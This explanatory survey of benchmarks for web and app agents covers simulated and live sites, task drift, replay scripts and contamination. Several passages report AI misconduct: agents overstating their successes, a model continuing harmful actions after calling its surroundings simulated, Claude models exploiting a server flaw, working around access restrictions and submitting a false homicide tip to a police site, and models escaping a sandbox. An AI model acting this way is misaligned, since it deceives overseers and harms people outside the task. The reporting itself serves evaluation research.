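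The size of each effect depends on the severity that Bai and colleagues chose. A 35% click failure rate is unrealistic for a working shop, and websites rarely require double clicks, although desktop programs often do. The table is therefore better evidence that agents depend on familiar conventions than that double clicks are the web's main difficulty. The sites also differ from real ones because they are built so that every task can be completed.

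Disturbances also made the agents' own reports less reliable. When clicks were altered, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. A simulation that leaves out these disturbances may make an agent look more trustworthy as well as more capable.

### Pop-ups that mislead

The pop-ups in StressWeb lowered agents' scores by about 11 points. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually handled harmless pop-ups correctly when they had a close button, so the team tested a deceptive one on REAL. It offered free bitcoin and had a large green button marked "ACCEPT", which led to an unrelated website.

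Across the 112 tasks, GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 runs, the small open model GPT-OSS in 110 and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. Some agents noticed they were on the wrong site and tried to leave, but usually ended up on another wrong one. Others continued the task on the wrong site, including one that was supposed to shop on Omnizon and typed "laptop" into the search box of a prank website.

A benchmark that includes only harmless pop-ups would not reveal this weakness. How closely it resembles real interfaces in this respect depends on both the number of interruptions and what they prompt the agent to do.

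### Appearance and content

Ullrich and colleagues gave seven agents 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in eight versions of the same apps. Some versions changed the appearance by using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or an ornate font. Others changed the text by translating it into German, lengthening the descriptions or adding misleading statements, such as a banner saying that the task was already complete. The apps worked the same way in every version, and the checker examined the apps' full state, so a difference in success should come from the presentation or from chance.

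The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4% depending on the version of the interface. Stronger models varied less on average, but their success rates on single tasks still varied considerably. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded at sending a message in 75% of runs in one version and 20% in another, while GPT-4o ranged from 42% to zero. Each task was run only a few times per version, so some of this single-task variation is probably due to chance.

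To separate chance from the effect of the version, the team measured how much an agent's results varied when it repeated a task in one version and how much they varied across all versions. For Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, results varied more than twice as much across versions as within one. Testers who repeat a benchmark on one fixed copy of an app would get steady results and could easily conclude that these agents were dependable.

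The effects were hard to predict, which is the best support for the premise that people can't judge resemblance by eye. The dark theme hurt UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, but did not have the same effect on the other agents. German text made some models worse and others better. A higher screen resolution usually helped UI-TARS but lowered its success with the dark theme. Long or hostile text led Qwen2.5-VL to open an irrelevant app in 40% to 45% of runs, compared with 3% in the default version.

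The tasks needed only a few steps, and the apps were much simpler than commercial ones. Ullrich and colleagues chose simple tasks to isolate the effect of each change, so the results don't show how much the look of a real calendar would affect an agent doing an hour of office work. The effect could be larger on long tasks, which give an agent more chances to go wrong, or smaller if the agent has time to recover from its mistakes.

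### How controls work

A simulated site with only plain text boxes and buttons may leave out the controls that cause most trouble. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests 97 kinds of control separately, from menus to sliders, with 30 tasks for each (2,910 in total). Language models wrote the tasks and built the pages, almost all from three collections of ready-made controls that commercial sites also use. A person then completed every task twice to confirm that it worked. After cleaning, the recordings of this person's attempts average 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds.

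In one task, a page shows three similar tables, for orders, invoices and payouts. The agent has to filter the invoices to show late payments in euros and then click that table's "Apply" button. It fails if it changes the wrong table or chooses the right filters without applying them.

Six models attempted the tasks in four formats, with up to 20 steps each. They succeeded on an average of 91.6% of tasks with menus and other navigation controls, but only 47.7% of those that involved dragging items or resizing areas. The rates for some single controls were lower still:

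- columns that the user can resize, 24.4%
- the bar that divides two parts of a window, 38.3%
- sliders with two ends, 39.9%

People need one or two movements for each of these. Agents usually found the right slider but couldn't work out how far to move it, so they moved it back and forth past the target value until they ran out of steps. Guan and colleagues found no control that was hard for people but easy for agents.

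Moderate clutter around a control also lowered success, by 14.3 points for agents that worked from screenshots and coordinates but by only 0.2 points for those that also had the accessibility tree. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 did better with screenshots and coordinates (86.1%) than with the tree (81.6%), but on moderately cluttered pages it did worse (72.6% against 82.3%). A developer who tested both formats only on uncluttered pages would therefore have chosen the one that does worse on cluttered pages.

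Success rates on individual controls may not predict success on whole websites. Guan and colleagues multiply the chances of operating each control, which gives about 33% for five controls at 80% each. But a real site may let an agent type a date instead of using the calendar, and an agent that fails with a control once may fail with it every time. Guan and colleagues leave it to later work to test how success on single controls relates to success on complete workflows. WebPageBench would suit such a test because its controls are interchangeable, so researchers can swap one control within a longer task.

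### Sites that language models generate

Experiments on single features show what a simulation should include, but building realistic sites by hand takes a lot of work. Yuan and colleagues automated the building process in WebForge, which uses a separate agent for each of four stages.

The first agent plans a task and a website together. One model drafts the plan with settings that encourage variety, and a second revises it to remove errors and match a chosen level of difficulty. In one plan, a user wants to hold a wedding at a garden venue in May 2026. The date must fall in one of the two cheapest price bands, and the white roses must be in full bloom. The prices appear in an image of a coloured calendar, and the flowering times in an image of a chart. Only 15 to 19 May meets both conditions, and the user prefers a Saturday, so the date is 16 May. The venue costs $3,200 and catering for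 80 guests costs $7,200. A 10% service fee, which the site mentions on only one earlier page, brings the total to $11,440.

The second agent builds the site. It looks at real websites for design ideas and collects real pictures, product details and news text. The pages have no server, so the browser stores the contents of a shopping basket. If the task involves an action such as a booking, the site produces a code that depends on what the agent being tested has done, and that agent has to report the code. The answers are in encrypted files, and wrong actions can produce plausible but false codes, which makes it harder to pass by reading the site's source.

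A third agent checks the site against a list of rules, repairs it and adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and delays. A fourth agent follows the planned solution in a real browser. It rejects the task if the reasoning is wrong, an action fails three times in a row, the result differs from the reference answer, or the solution takes more than 50 steps. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74.1%) passed. In a smaller trial, the share that passed fell to 59.5% without plan revision and to 51.4% without plan revision or repair.

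This validation is good evidence that a task is possible, but weaker evidence that it is fair. The validating agent already has the solution, so it may not notice that the instruction is ambiguous or that a second answer is equally good. Yuan and colleagues tested 14 model configurations, and 107 of the final tasks went unsolved by all of them. Most of these were at the hardest level, but 15 were at the easiest, where about ten configurations solved the average task. Those 15 are the best place for human reviewers to start looking for unfair tasks.

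The filter also changes the mix of tasks. It kept 88.9% of information-finding tasks but only 63.9% of tasks involving shopping and other transactions. If the rejected transaction tasks tended to have more complicated pages, the benchmark is easier than the full set of planned tasks.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate, 75.9%. The result doesn't show how much the added pop-ups and delays affect agents' success, because Yuan and colleagues did not publish scores for the same sites without them. Their tests of the repair stage measured only how many tasks passed validation.

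### Which differences matter, and which remain untested

The studies don't share a common scale because they used different models and tasks, and each team chose how severe its changes would be. Allowing for these differences, the largest drops in performance came from network errors, altered click rules, deceptive pop-ups and controls that require dragging. In StressWeb, clutter in the DOM had the smallest effect. Changes in appearance affected many agents modestly and a few severely, so benchmark makers who want to compare models can't ignore them.

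These experiments hardly cover two of the six dimensions, the depth of a site's functions and the amount of data it holds. No team varied the depth while keeping the task the same, for instance by adding a refund system and a loyalty scheme to a shop where the agent only had to buy a kettle. No team tested the same request with a hundred products and then with a million, and OpenApps changed the wording of the data but not the amount. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sites have tens to hundreds of products while a real shop may have millions, and that static pages can't reproduce prices that change by the second or several people editing one document.

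WebArena's browser also opens with the customer already logged in, and none of the experiments added a session that expires halfway through an order. Combinations of disturbances need more work too, because Bai and colleagues applied theirs one at a time. A real page may be slow, cluttered and covered by a cookie notice all at once, and an agent that can recover from each of these separately may still run out of steps when they occur together.

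The most direct test would give the same agents matching tasks on a replica and on the original site. None of these studies ran such a test, though REAL's copies of well-known sites would suit it. Yuan and colleagues offer indirect evidence by comparing WebForge's rankings with those of the separate Browser Use Benchmark. WebForge ranks Gemini 3 Pro above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both above GPT-5.2. The Browser Use Benchmark ranks the first two in the same order and both above GPT-5. Only two models appear in both rankings, so two unrelated benchmarks would agree on their order half the time.

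### Agents that take a page for a simulation

An agent might also act differently if it thinks a page is simulated. The best evidence comes from security exercises, which are very different from ordinary web tasks. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation but were actually connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and continued with harmful actions. When Anthropic replayed the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model decided that it was using a replica of the whole internet and stopped when it realised this was wrong, though in most reruns it continued.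 Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The Mythos 5 replays suggest that a model's statement that a page is simulated does not reliably predict what it would do on a real one. Anthropic also warns against inferring what a model believes from what it writes, since Mythos 5's reasoning seemed biased towards whatever let it continue the task. For web benchmarks, this matters most when a task tests caution, such as whether an agent asks before spending money, because an agent that treats the shop as simulated has less reason to ask.

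## Live websites and change over time

In a live-site benchmark, the agent works on the website that customers use, with its full catalogue, current prices, pop-ups and delays, so the benchmark's makers don't have to ask how closely their pages resemble real ones. Nobody has to build or host a copy, so a benchmark can cover far more sites. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counts four websites in WebArena and 11 in REAL, compared with 136 in Online-Mind2Web and 258 in AssistantBench.

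When a benchmark uses live websites, its makers lose control of the test. A shop can redesign its pages, sell out of an item or block automated visitors on any day, and it may show different pages in different countries. Testers also can't read the shop's order records, so they usually rely on a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded.

XLANG Lab's OSWorld, which uses live websites for some tasks, had most of these problems. In the 15 months after its release, Google's search page and several shopping sites detected agents as bots and blocked them, NBA.com blocked visitors from some regions, and the car-rental company Budget added a CAPTCHA to its site. One task required exporting results from Speedtest.net as a file, but the site removed that option.

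### How quickly tasks go out of date

Drift is change in sites, software or data that alters a task after its release. Two teams have measured it on Mind2Web's tasks, which date from 2023. Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) found in *WebCanvas* that 12% of the tasks they sampled had expired within a year. Xue and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks and found that 47% either were invalid or had an outdated recorded solution.

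The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. At 12% a year, about 23% of tasks would expire in two years, not 47%, so many of the 47% may still be possible by a new route. Drift may also have sped up, or Xue and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard. An outdated recording makes a benchmark unreliable if the benchmark compares agents' actions with it, but matters much less if the benchmark judges only the result.

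Even the lower rate can distort comparisons. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of working tasks. If 12% of the tasks expire and testers keep them in the set, its score will fall to about 53% with no change in its ability. A newer agent that succeeds on 68% of the working tasks would then score about 60%, and so appear no better than the first agent did before the tasks expired.

Changes to a website can also break the checker while the task still works. One OSWorld checker looked for a page element by its class, `search-date`. Classes are labels that web designers use to style parts of a page. The website's owners removed the class, and the checker began to fail agents that had done the task correctly. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, reliance on outdated websites made OSWorld underestimate agents' performance by 28 percentage points. That figure applies to only part of the benchmark,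 and most OSWorld tasks don't involve a website, so the effect on the total score was much smaller.

### The repair of OSWorld

XLANG Lab released the repaired benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025, after about ten people had worked on it for two months. To keep scores as continuous as possible, they mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone. Some checkers now examine a page's address instead of its structure, and some accept an approximately correct address. This helps if addresses change less often than page elements, but a change to the address of Apple's product-comparison page had itself helped break a task.

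The team also had to alter some tasks. It replaced the ticket seller SeatGeek, which blocked agents, with Ticketek, and extended booking periods from four months to eight or more. It ran some tasks through a proxy to give them a different network address, and marked the tasks most likely to change again. It also began to build simulated pages for tasks that depended heavily on outside sites.

OSWorld-Verified replaced the old version in place, and XLANG Lab asks people who run the latest version to compare their results only with other new results. Comparing old and new results can mislead. If drift has made ten of 100 tasks impossible and an agent succeeds on half of the other 90, it scores 45%. After a repair, the same agent should score about 50%, so a rival that scores 50% on the repaired version is no better.

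The repair would change agents' scores by different amounts, so adding five points to every old score wouldn't solve the problem. An agent that succeeds on 80% of working tasks would gain eight points, while one that succeeds on 20% would gain two. Some scores could fall, because a few of the new instructions forbid methods that the old wording allowed, such as opening a separate web browser.

XLANG Lab therefore reran a range of agents on the repaired tasks, but for people it kept the original study's estimate of about 72%. It reported that the best agent, which scored 60.76%, had reached 84.4% of human performance. This figure divides a score on the repaired tasks by a score on the original ones. Clearer instructions and fairer checkers would probably have helped people too, in which case the agent reached less than 84.4% of human performance.

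### Online-Mind2Web and the gap from WebVoyager

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web to replace the outdated tasks with working ones. They removed tasks that were ambiguous, impossible, or on sites with strong protection against bots. Of the 300 tasks in the benchmark, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, 24 are rewritten, 34 come from WebCanvas's updated set, and 75 are new. People need at most five steps for the 83 easy tasks and at least 11 for the 74 hard ones.

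Six agents attempted every task in early 2025. Each started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements, so the results don't depend on WebJudge, which agreed with people on about 85% of the runs.

On Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 agent on 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. The best of those four was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, which is why the paper's title calls progress a possible illusion. Published scores on WebVoyager were higher, at 87% for Operator and 89% for Browser Use, which scored 30.0% on Online-Mind2Web.

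Xue and colleagues attribute the gap to WebVoyager covering only 15 sites, many of its tasks having shortcuts, and its judge being too lenient. To test for shortcuts, they built an agent that could only write a Google query and open one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks and only 3% of the hard ones among them. Browser Use's published score came from WebVoyager's lenient judge, which may help explain its especially large drop.

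The evidence for shortcuts is strong, but it doesn't show how much of the gap each cause explains. Emergence WebVoyager keeps the original sites but has stricter tasks and scoring. Operator scores 68.6% on it, which is much closer to 61.3% than to 87%. This suggests that loose tasks and lenient scoring mattered more than the narrow range of sites, though Emergence WebVoyager also added harder tasks.

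Even Online-Mind2Web may be easier than the web as a whole, because it leaves out sites that block agents. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but the scores then omit tasks that agents would fail in real use, such as buying a ticket from a blocked site.

More than half of Operator's failures (57.7%) involved filters or sorting. It might overlook a price limit or set the wrong date range. It also explored much more than the other agents, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

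By October 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had results from 22 evaluations of Online-Mind2Web, with two harnesses and 12 models. SeeAct with GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%, and cost $171 to run. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. Operator's earlier score was higher than both, although GPT-5 is the newer model. The harness, the scoring and half a year of changes to the websites could all have contributed to the difference, and the scores alone can't show how much each did.

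These 2025 scores are too old to show how well agents perform in late 2026. The best result on OSWorld-Verified rose from 60.76% in July 2025 to 90.2% in August 2026, and agents have probably improved on live websites too.

### Reaching the page and giving the answer

An agent can find the right page and still give the user the wrong answer, so Dong, Fu and colleagues designed WebRetriever to measure separately whether the agent finds the page and whether it answers correctly. Its 1,550 tasks cover 800 websites, including the busiest sites in eight sectors and many specialist ones. Industry experts, managers, data analysts and students wrote tasks for sites in fields they knew.

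In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent only has to reach the right page, with the right search terms and filters. In another set of 1,000, the agent also gets written directions for the site; 550 tasks are in both sets. In the remaining 100 tasks, the agent must also extract the answer from the page's text, a document or a chart. The table shows success rates as judged by people.

| Agent | Reach the page | Reach the page with directions | Reach the page and extract the answer |
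|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 45.2% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.1% | 36.3% | 16.0% |
| Browser Use | 24.0% | 31.6% | 11.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 16.5% | 24.8% | 8.0% |
| Agent-E | 11.6% | 20.4% | 9.0% |
| SeeAct | 9.2% | 17.1% | 6.0% |

The columns use different tasks, so the drop from the first to the last doesn't measure the difficulty of extracting answers. To measure that, Dong, Fu and colleagues scored the last 100 tasks both on whether the agent reached the right page and on whether it gave the right answer. Gemini reached the page in 43% of them but answered correctly in only 21%. For Claude, the figures were 34% and 16%. Success rates based only on reaching the page would therefore have been about twice as high as those based on correct answers.

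Each model therefore answered correctly about half the time when it reached the page (49% for Gemini and 47% for Claude). Gemini's lead is only five correct answers, and it seems to come from finding the page more often, not from reading it better.

Adding directions to the first 1,000 tasks raised success by 8.3 points for Gemini and 8.4 for Claude, about as much as the table suggests.

WebRetriever also offers a partial substitute for the records that testers can't read on a live site. Its judge, NavEval, receives the requests that the browser sent to the website, along with the agent's actions and the last screenshot. WebArena Verified applies fixed rules to similar traffic, but such rules would be hard to write and maintain for 800 sites, so NavEval uses a language model to interpret the requests. These can show which dates or filters an agent applied even when the last screenshot doesn't,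 which is useful because Operator often got them wrong.

NavEval agreed with people on 91.2% of runs, compared with 81.0% for WebJudge with the same underlying model. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because agents failed almost 80% of the basic navigation tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people almost 80% of the time on those tasks. NavEval also slightly overestimated success on them, giving an average success rate of 23.6%, compared with 21.1% according to people.

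### Harm to other people's websites

An order for a kettle on a simulated site changes only the benchmark's database, but on a live site someone may ship the kettle. Benchmark makers can reduce this risk by asking agents to find things rather than buy or book them, but then they don't test whether agents can complete the purchase or booking, and an agent may still do more than the task requires.

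Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several unintended actions by Claude models, some of them on US government websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data access, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a page-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

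On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, during a test that required it to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote that it might have information about a case and had seen someone who matched the description. The website contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

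The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Asking an agent to stop just before submitting a form may not be enough either. In a separate case Anderson describes, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first.

These cases show that harm is possible, but not how common it is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not report how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs. A test that lets a model invent tasks on random pages is probably riskier than a benchmark whose tasks people have written and reviewed. But live benchmarks involve many runs. The 22 evaluations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 300 tasks each, would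 amount to 6,600 visits to other people's websites.

Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of stored transcripts that began in July 2026, so benchmark makers who keep only scores might never notice similar harm. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the report. Blocking known cases is easier than catching new ones. The company has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Until access returns, these evaluations can't measure how its agents perform on live websites.

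### What each remedy gives up

Benchmark makers have four main ways to deal with changes to live websites, and each gives up some of the usefulness of a live site or some of the comparability of a fixed test.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A script fills in dates at the time of the test | Expired dates | Fixed answers; it also does nothing about redesigns or blocks |
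| Makers replace tasks that stop working | A growing number of impossible tasks | An unchanged set of tasks |
| Agents use recorded pages | Changes during and between tests | Freedom to try a route that nobody recorded |
| Agents use replicas | Changes, blocks and harm to others | Variety of sites, and resemblance as the originals change |

Filling in dates takes little effort and works well for hotels and flights, but the price and availability of a room 30 days ahead still depend on the season. Benchmark makers can keep answers from changing by choosing only stable facts, as AssistantBench does and as WebRetriever does for its tasks that require an answer. Such a benchmark can't test requests for current prices or available restaurant tables, which are among the main reasons people use live websites.

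Online-Mind2Web and WebRetriever both promise to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. If 12% of tasks expired each year, Online-Mind2Web would need about 36 new tasks a year and WebRetriever about 186. Both define difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, which is only a rough guide to what agents find hard, as the sliders and resizable columns in ComponentBench showed. The replacements could therefore change scores, so published results need to state the version of the task set as well as the date.

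Recorded pages give every agent the same test, but Xue and colleagues object that agents can't explore them and must follow the recorded route. Recordings are therefore better for testing single steps than whole tasks. Replicas allow exploration and are the only one of the four remedies that lets an agent safely complete a purchase. But a replica of a shop's 2023 website becomes less like the real site each time the owner redesigns it. Scores on the replica stay comparable over the years, but they become weaker evidence of how agents perform on current websites.

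Researchers who want to know which of two agents is better on live websites can test both in the same period and from the same country, so that most changes affect both. To measure progress over several years, they need replicas of the websites or some way to estimate drift. They can estimate drift by rerunning an old agent alongside each new one. If the old agent's score has fallen by more than chance would explain, the websites or tasks have probably become harder for it. This works only if the old model and its harness are still available unchanged, and companies often retire models within a few years.

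## Memorised solutions, varied starting states and margins of error

Simulated sites and virtual machines avoid drift because testers can restore the same starting state before every run. But if nothing changes between runs, a series of clicks that worked once will usually work again. For *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, published in May 2026, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta tested how well an agent could do with stored clicks alone. For each task, they recorded the actions from a successful run by a leading model. A script of about one megabyte then repeated them in order without any input from the screen.

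| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that made the recordings | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| The model's success rate | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| The script's success rate | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The script led by fewer than two tasks on OSWorld, which is effectively a tie, and by about eight on MobileWorld. The MobileWorld comparison covers only 96 of the benchmark's 201 tasks, because the team could not run the others reliably. Forty needed outside services, 57 depended on unstable servers, and eight shopping tasks failed in every run of every model. The starting states vary in DigiWorld, the team's own phone benchmark, and the script failed almost every task there.

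### How a copy can beat the original

A model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. The script does better because its makers choose which run to store after seeing the results.

The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is called pass@k. If an agent has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Therefore:

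pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.3 and *k* is 5, the probability that all five attempts fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so pass@5 is about 83%.

Suppose a tester records five attempts at this task and stores a successful one, if there is one, as a script. In a deterministic environment, the same actions from the same starting state always have the same result, so a stored success will work every time. The probability that at least one of the five attempts succeeds, and therefore that the script does, is 83%, although the model itself succeeds on only 30% of its attempts. With 20 recorded attempts, the script's chance would rise to 99.9%. The same reasoning applies to every task, so the script's expected success rate on the whole benchmark equals the model's pass@k.

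OSWorld meets the proof's main condition only approximately. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) removed the randomness from three small models' output. If OSWorld were fully deterministic, each agent would then have succeeded in all its runs of a task or in none. But an agent built on a Qwen model succeeded in 29.3% of runs overall, and in all three runs on only 16.6% of tasks. Small differences in timing or on the screen probably changed what it did. A script that ignores the screen avoids some of these problems but can still click before a window has opened.

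Programmers devised pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, for evaluating code. They can test five programs written by a model and keep the one that works, and the failed programs do no harm. But an agent that buys the wrong train ticket four times before it buys the right one has spent the user's money on all five. D'Oro and colleagues therefore object to using pass@k for agents that act in interfaces. The any-of-three success rates in ST-WebAgentBench are open to the same objection.

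Someone who gives an agent a task once needs to know how often a single attempt succeeds, and someone who repeats the task every week also needs to know how often all the attempts succeed. Both rates can be far below pass@k, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

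Their three-run tests also show that success is spread unevenly across tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs and completed 61.2% of tasks in all three runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 35% of tasks in all three. The model must therefore succeed almost every time on many tasks and fail almost every time on many others. Vague instructions caused some of the inconsistency. When the team rewrote them to state what the checker required, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

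### What the replay result shows

The experiment shows that an agent can memorise solutions to fixed tasks, but not that current models have done so. The script had recordings of the exact test tasks, and nobody outside the AI companies knows whether their models saw anything similar in training. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks are "largely measuring whether the correct action sequence is known", which goes further than their evidence. The script could not have found any of the solutions itself and depended on a model that had completed each task at least once. That model may well have done so by reading the screen.

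Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7% on DigiWorld, where a memorised series of clicks usually fails. This is evidence that it can complete tasks without one. DigiWorld and OSWorld have different tasks, so the drop from its 70.6% on OSWorld doesn't measure memorisation. A direct test would vary the starting states of OSWorld's own tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did something close to this by making cosmetic changes to the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5% and GPT-5's from 57.6% to 56.1%, while Kimi 2.5's rose slightly. These models evidently didn't depend much on the exact look of the screen. But if the changes left the buttons where they were, memorised clicks would still have worked.

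Varying the details of a task is also less of an obstacle to an agent that can adapt stored solutions. In *DeltaReplay*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a phone agent that stores successful runs and compares each recorded step with the current screen. It repeats the step if it still fits, replaces old details such as a name or an amount, or leaves the step to an ordinary agent. On tasks from stored templates with new details, exact repetition solved 9.1%, the ordinary agent without memory 63.6%, and the adapted recordings 86.4%. The percentages suggest a small test of perhaps 22 tasks, but the differences are large.

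Whether that advantage invalidates a score depends on what the score is meant to show. Someone who files similar expenses every month would want an agent to reuse what worked last time. But such reuse would inflate a score meant to show how well an agent handles unfamiliar software.

### Leaked tasks and answers found during a run

An agent can also benefit if a task's instruction or reference answer leaked into the model's training data, or if the agent finds the answer during the run. These cases need different remedies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks into five kinds according to which remedies fail to stop them. The table applies this scheme to web and app benchmarks.

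| What the model obtains | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | A published instruction with its reference answer | Keep the tasks private |
| The material behind the task | The forum thread that inspired an OSWorld task, including the reply that solved it | Control the sources, or require several of them |
| A later outcome | The result of a match that had not taken place when someone wrote the task | Use events from after the model's training |
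| A familiar pattern | Thousands of practice runs in very similar shops | Change details that should not matter and compare the scores |
| The answer, during the run | A file or web page that contains the reference answers | Isolate the agent and read its trajectory |

A private test set prevents only the first kind. Benchmark makers can't rule out the last kind in advance, because it depends on the run. A task that is safe in a harness without internet access may be compromised in one with a search engine. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models in a security test escaped from their sandbox, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

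The scheme is easier to understand than to apply consistently. Two outside coders used it to classify what 29 published documents disclosed, and their median agreement was low (kappa = 0.21). None of the 41 documents in the full audit addressed all five kinds.

The best measurements of answers found during a run come from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents that search the web on six sets of medical questions. In one early set, an agent could find the answers to almost a quarter of the questions online. The team estimates that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. This assumes that leaked questions are as hard as the others, which may be wrong if websites tend to copy the easier ones.

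Memorised solutions are probably less of a problem for tasks that require the agent to change something. An agent that has learned that the correct order contains two kettles still has to place the order. The risk is greater for tasks that end in an answer, especially on live sites.

In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to describe how they protect against leaks and plan to update tasks, and to report the scores of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. For any benchmark with fixed starting states, it would also be useful to report the score of a replay script.

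### Five principles and 15 phone apps

D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for benchmark environments, which they call PRISM after the initials. They rated ten earlier benchmarks against them.

| Principle | What it requires | Benchmarks that fully meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification | The checker reads the app's internal records | 7 of 10 |
| Realistic environments | The apps look and work like real ones | 8 of 10 |
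| Integrity-checked configurations | Automatic checks confirm that each starting state suits its task | 0 of 10 |
| Sandboxed execution | The apps need no outside services, and testers can reset them exactly | 7 of 10 |
| Multifactorial variability | Several features of the starting state vary independently | 1 of 10 |

OpenApps is the benchmark that meets the last principle. The DigiWorld team built its own benchmark to meet all five principles, so it had an interest in these ratings, and some are debatable. The team credits OSWorld with not relying on the live internet, although several OSWorld tasks broke when outside websites changed. It rates OpenApps as only partly realistic because the apps are purpose-built. DigiWorld's apps are also purpose-built, but the team rates them as fully realistic because it considers them closer to commercial apps.

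DigiWorld's 15 Android apps include a bank, a shop, an email program and a smart-home controller. They have 387 scenarios between them. A scenario is a task template, such as sending an amount of money to a recipient, and four features of it can vary:

- the details of the request, such as $50 to Alice or $200 to Bob
- the app's data, such as three contacts or 50
- the theme, such as light or dark
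- the opening screen, such as the home page or the settings page

Each app has about ten sets of data, ten themes and ten opening screens, which gives more than 3.2 million combinations across the benchmark. Earlier experiments varied pages to find which features trouble agents, but here the variation also stops stored solutions from working. A recorded tap on the third contact may choose the wrong person or land on a page with no contacts. The replay script succeeded only at simple navigation, such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

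There are too many combinations to check by hand, so software applies three tests before any agent starts. First, the task must be possible. If the request is to send $200, the wallet must contain at least that much, and if it is to save an address, the app must have room for one more. Second, the task must be coherent, so the software fills in names and references from the app's own database. A request about a room in the smart home then refers to a room that exists there. Third, the task must not already be done, so the software runs the checker on the untouched starting state and removes the combination if it passes.

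These tests cover two of the task faults described earlier, impossible tasks and tasks already done, but not vague instructions. The first test checks only conditions that the developers wrote down or that the software could infer from the template. A task might pass it and still be impossible, for example because one theme hides a button. Running a known solution on a sample of the combinations would find some of these cases.

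### The cost of variation

D'Oro and colleagues argue that a test's low cost doesn't justify using it if it measures the wrong thing. Many runs from one starting state give a precise success rate for that state, but users need to know how an agent will do across all the states it might meet. DigiWorld averages more than 8,000 combinations per scenario, compared with one in a fixed benchmark, which could make testing expensive, but testers can sample the combinations at random instead of trying them all. At 20 runs per scenario, each model needs 7,740 runs, which take a few hours on parallel machines.

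The reply is convincing for testers who already repeat each task, because 20 runs from different starting states cost about as much as 20 runs from the same one. It is less convincing for long tasks, which most testers run only once. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 per task with OSWorld 2.0's reference harness, so 20 runs of all 108 workflows would cost about $156,000, and still about $17,000 with the cheaper harness from *StateAct*. Someone also has to build apps whose data and appearance can change, and the team expects extending its approach to desktop programs and websites to take considerable work.

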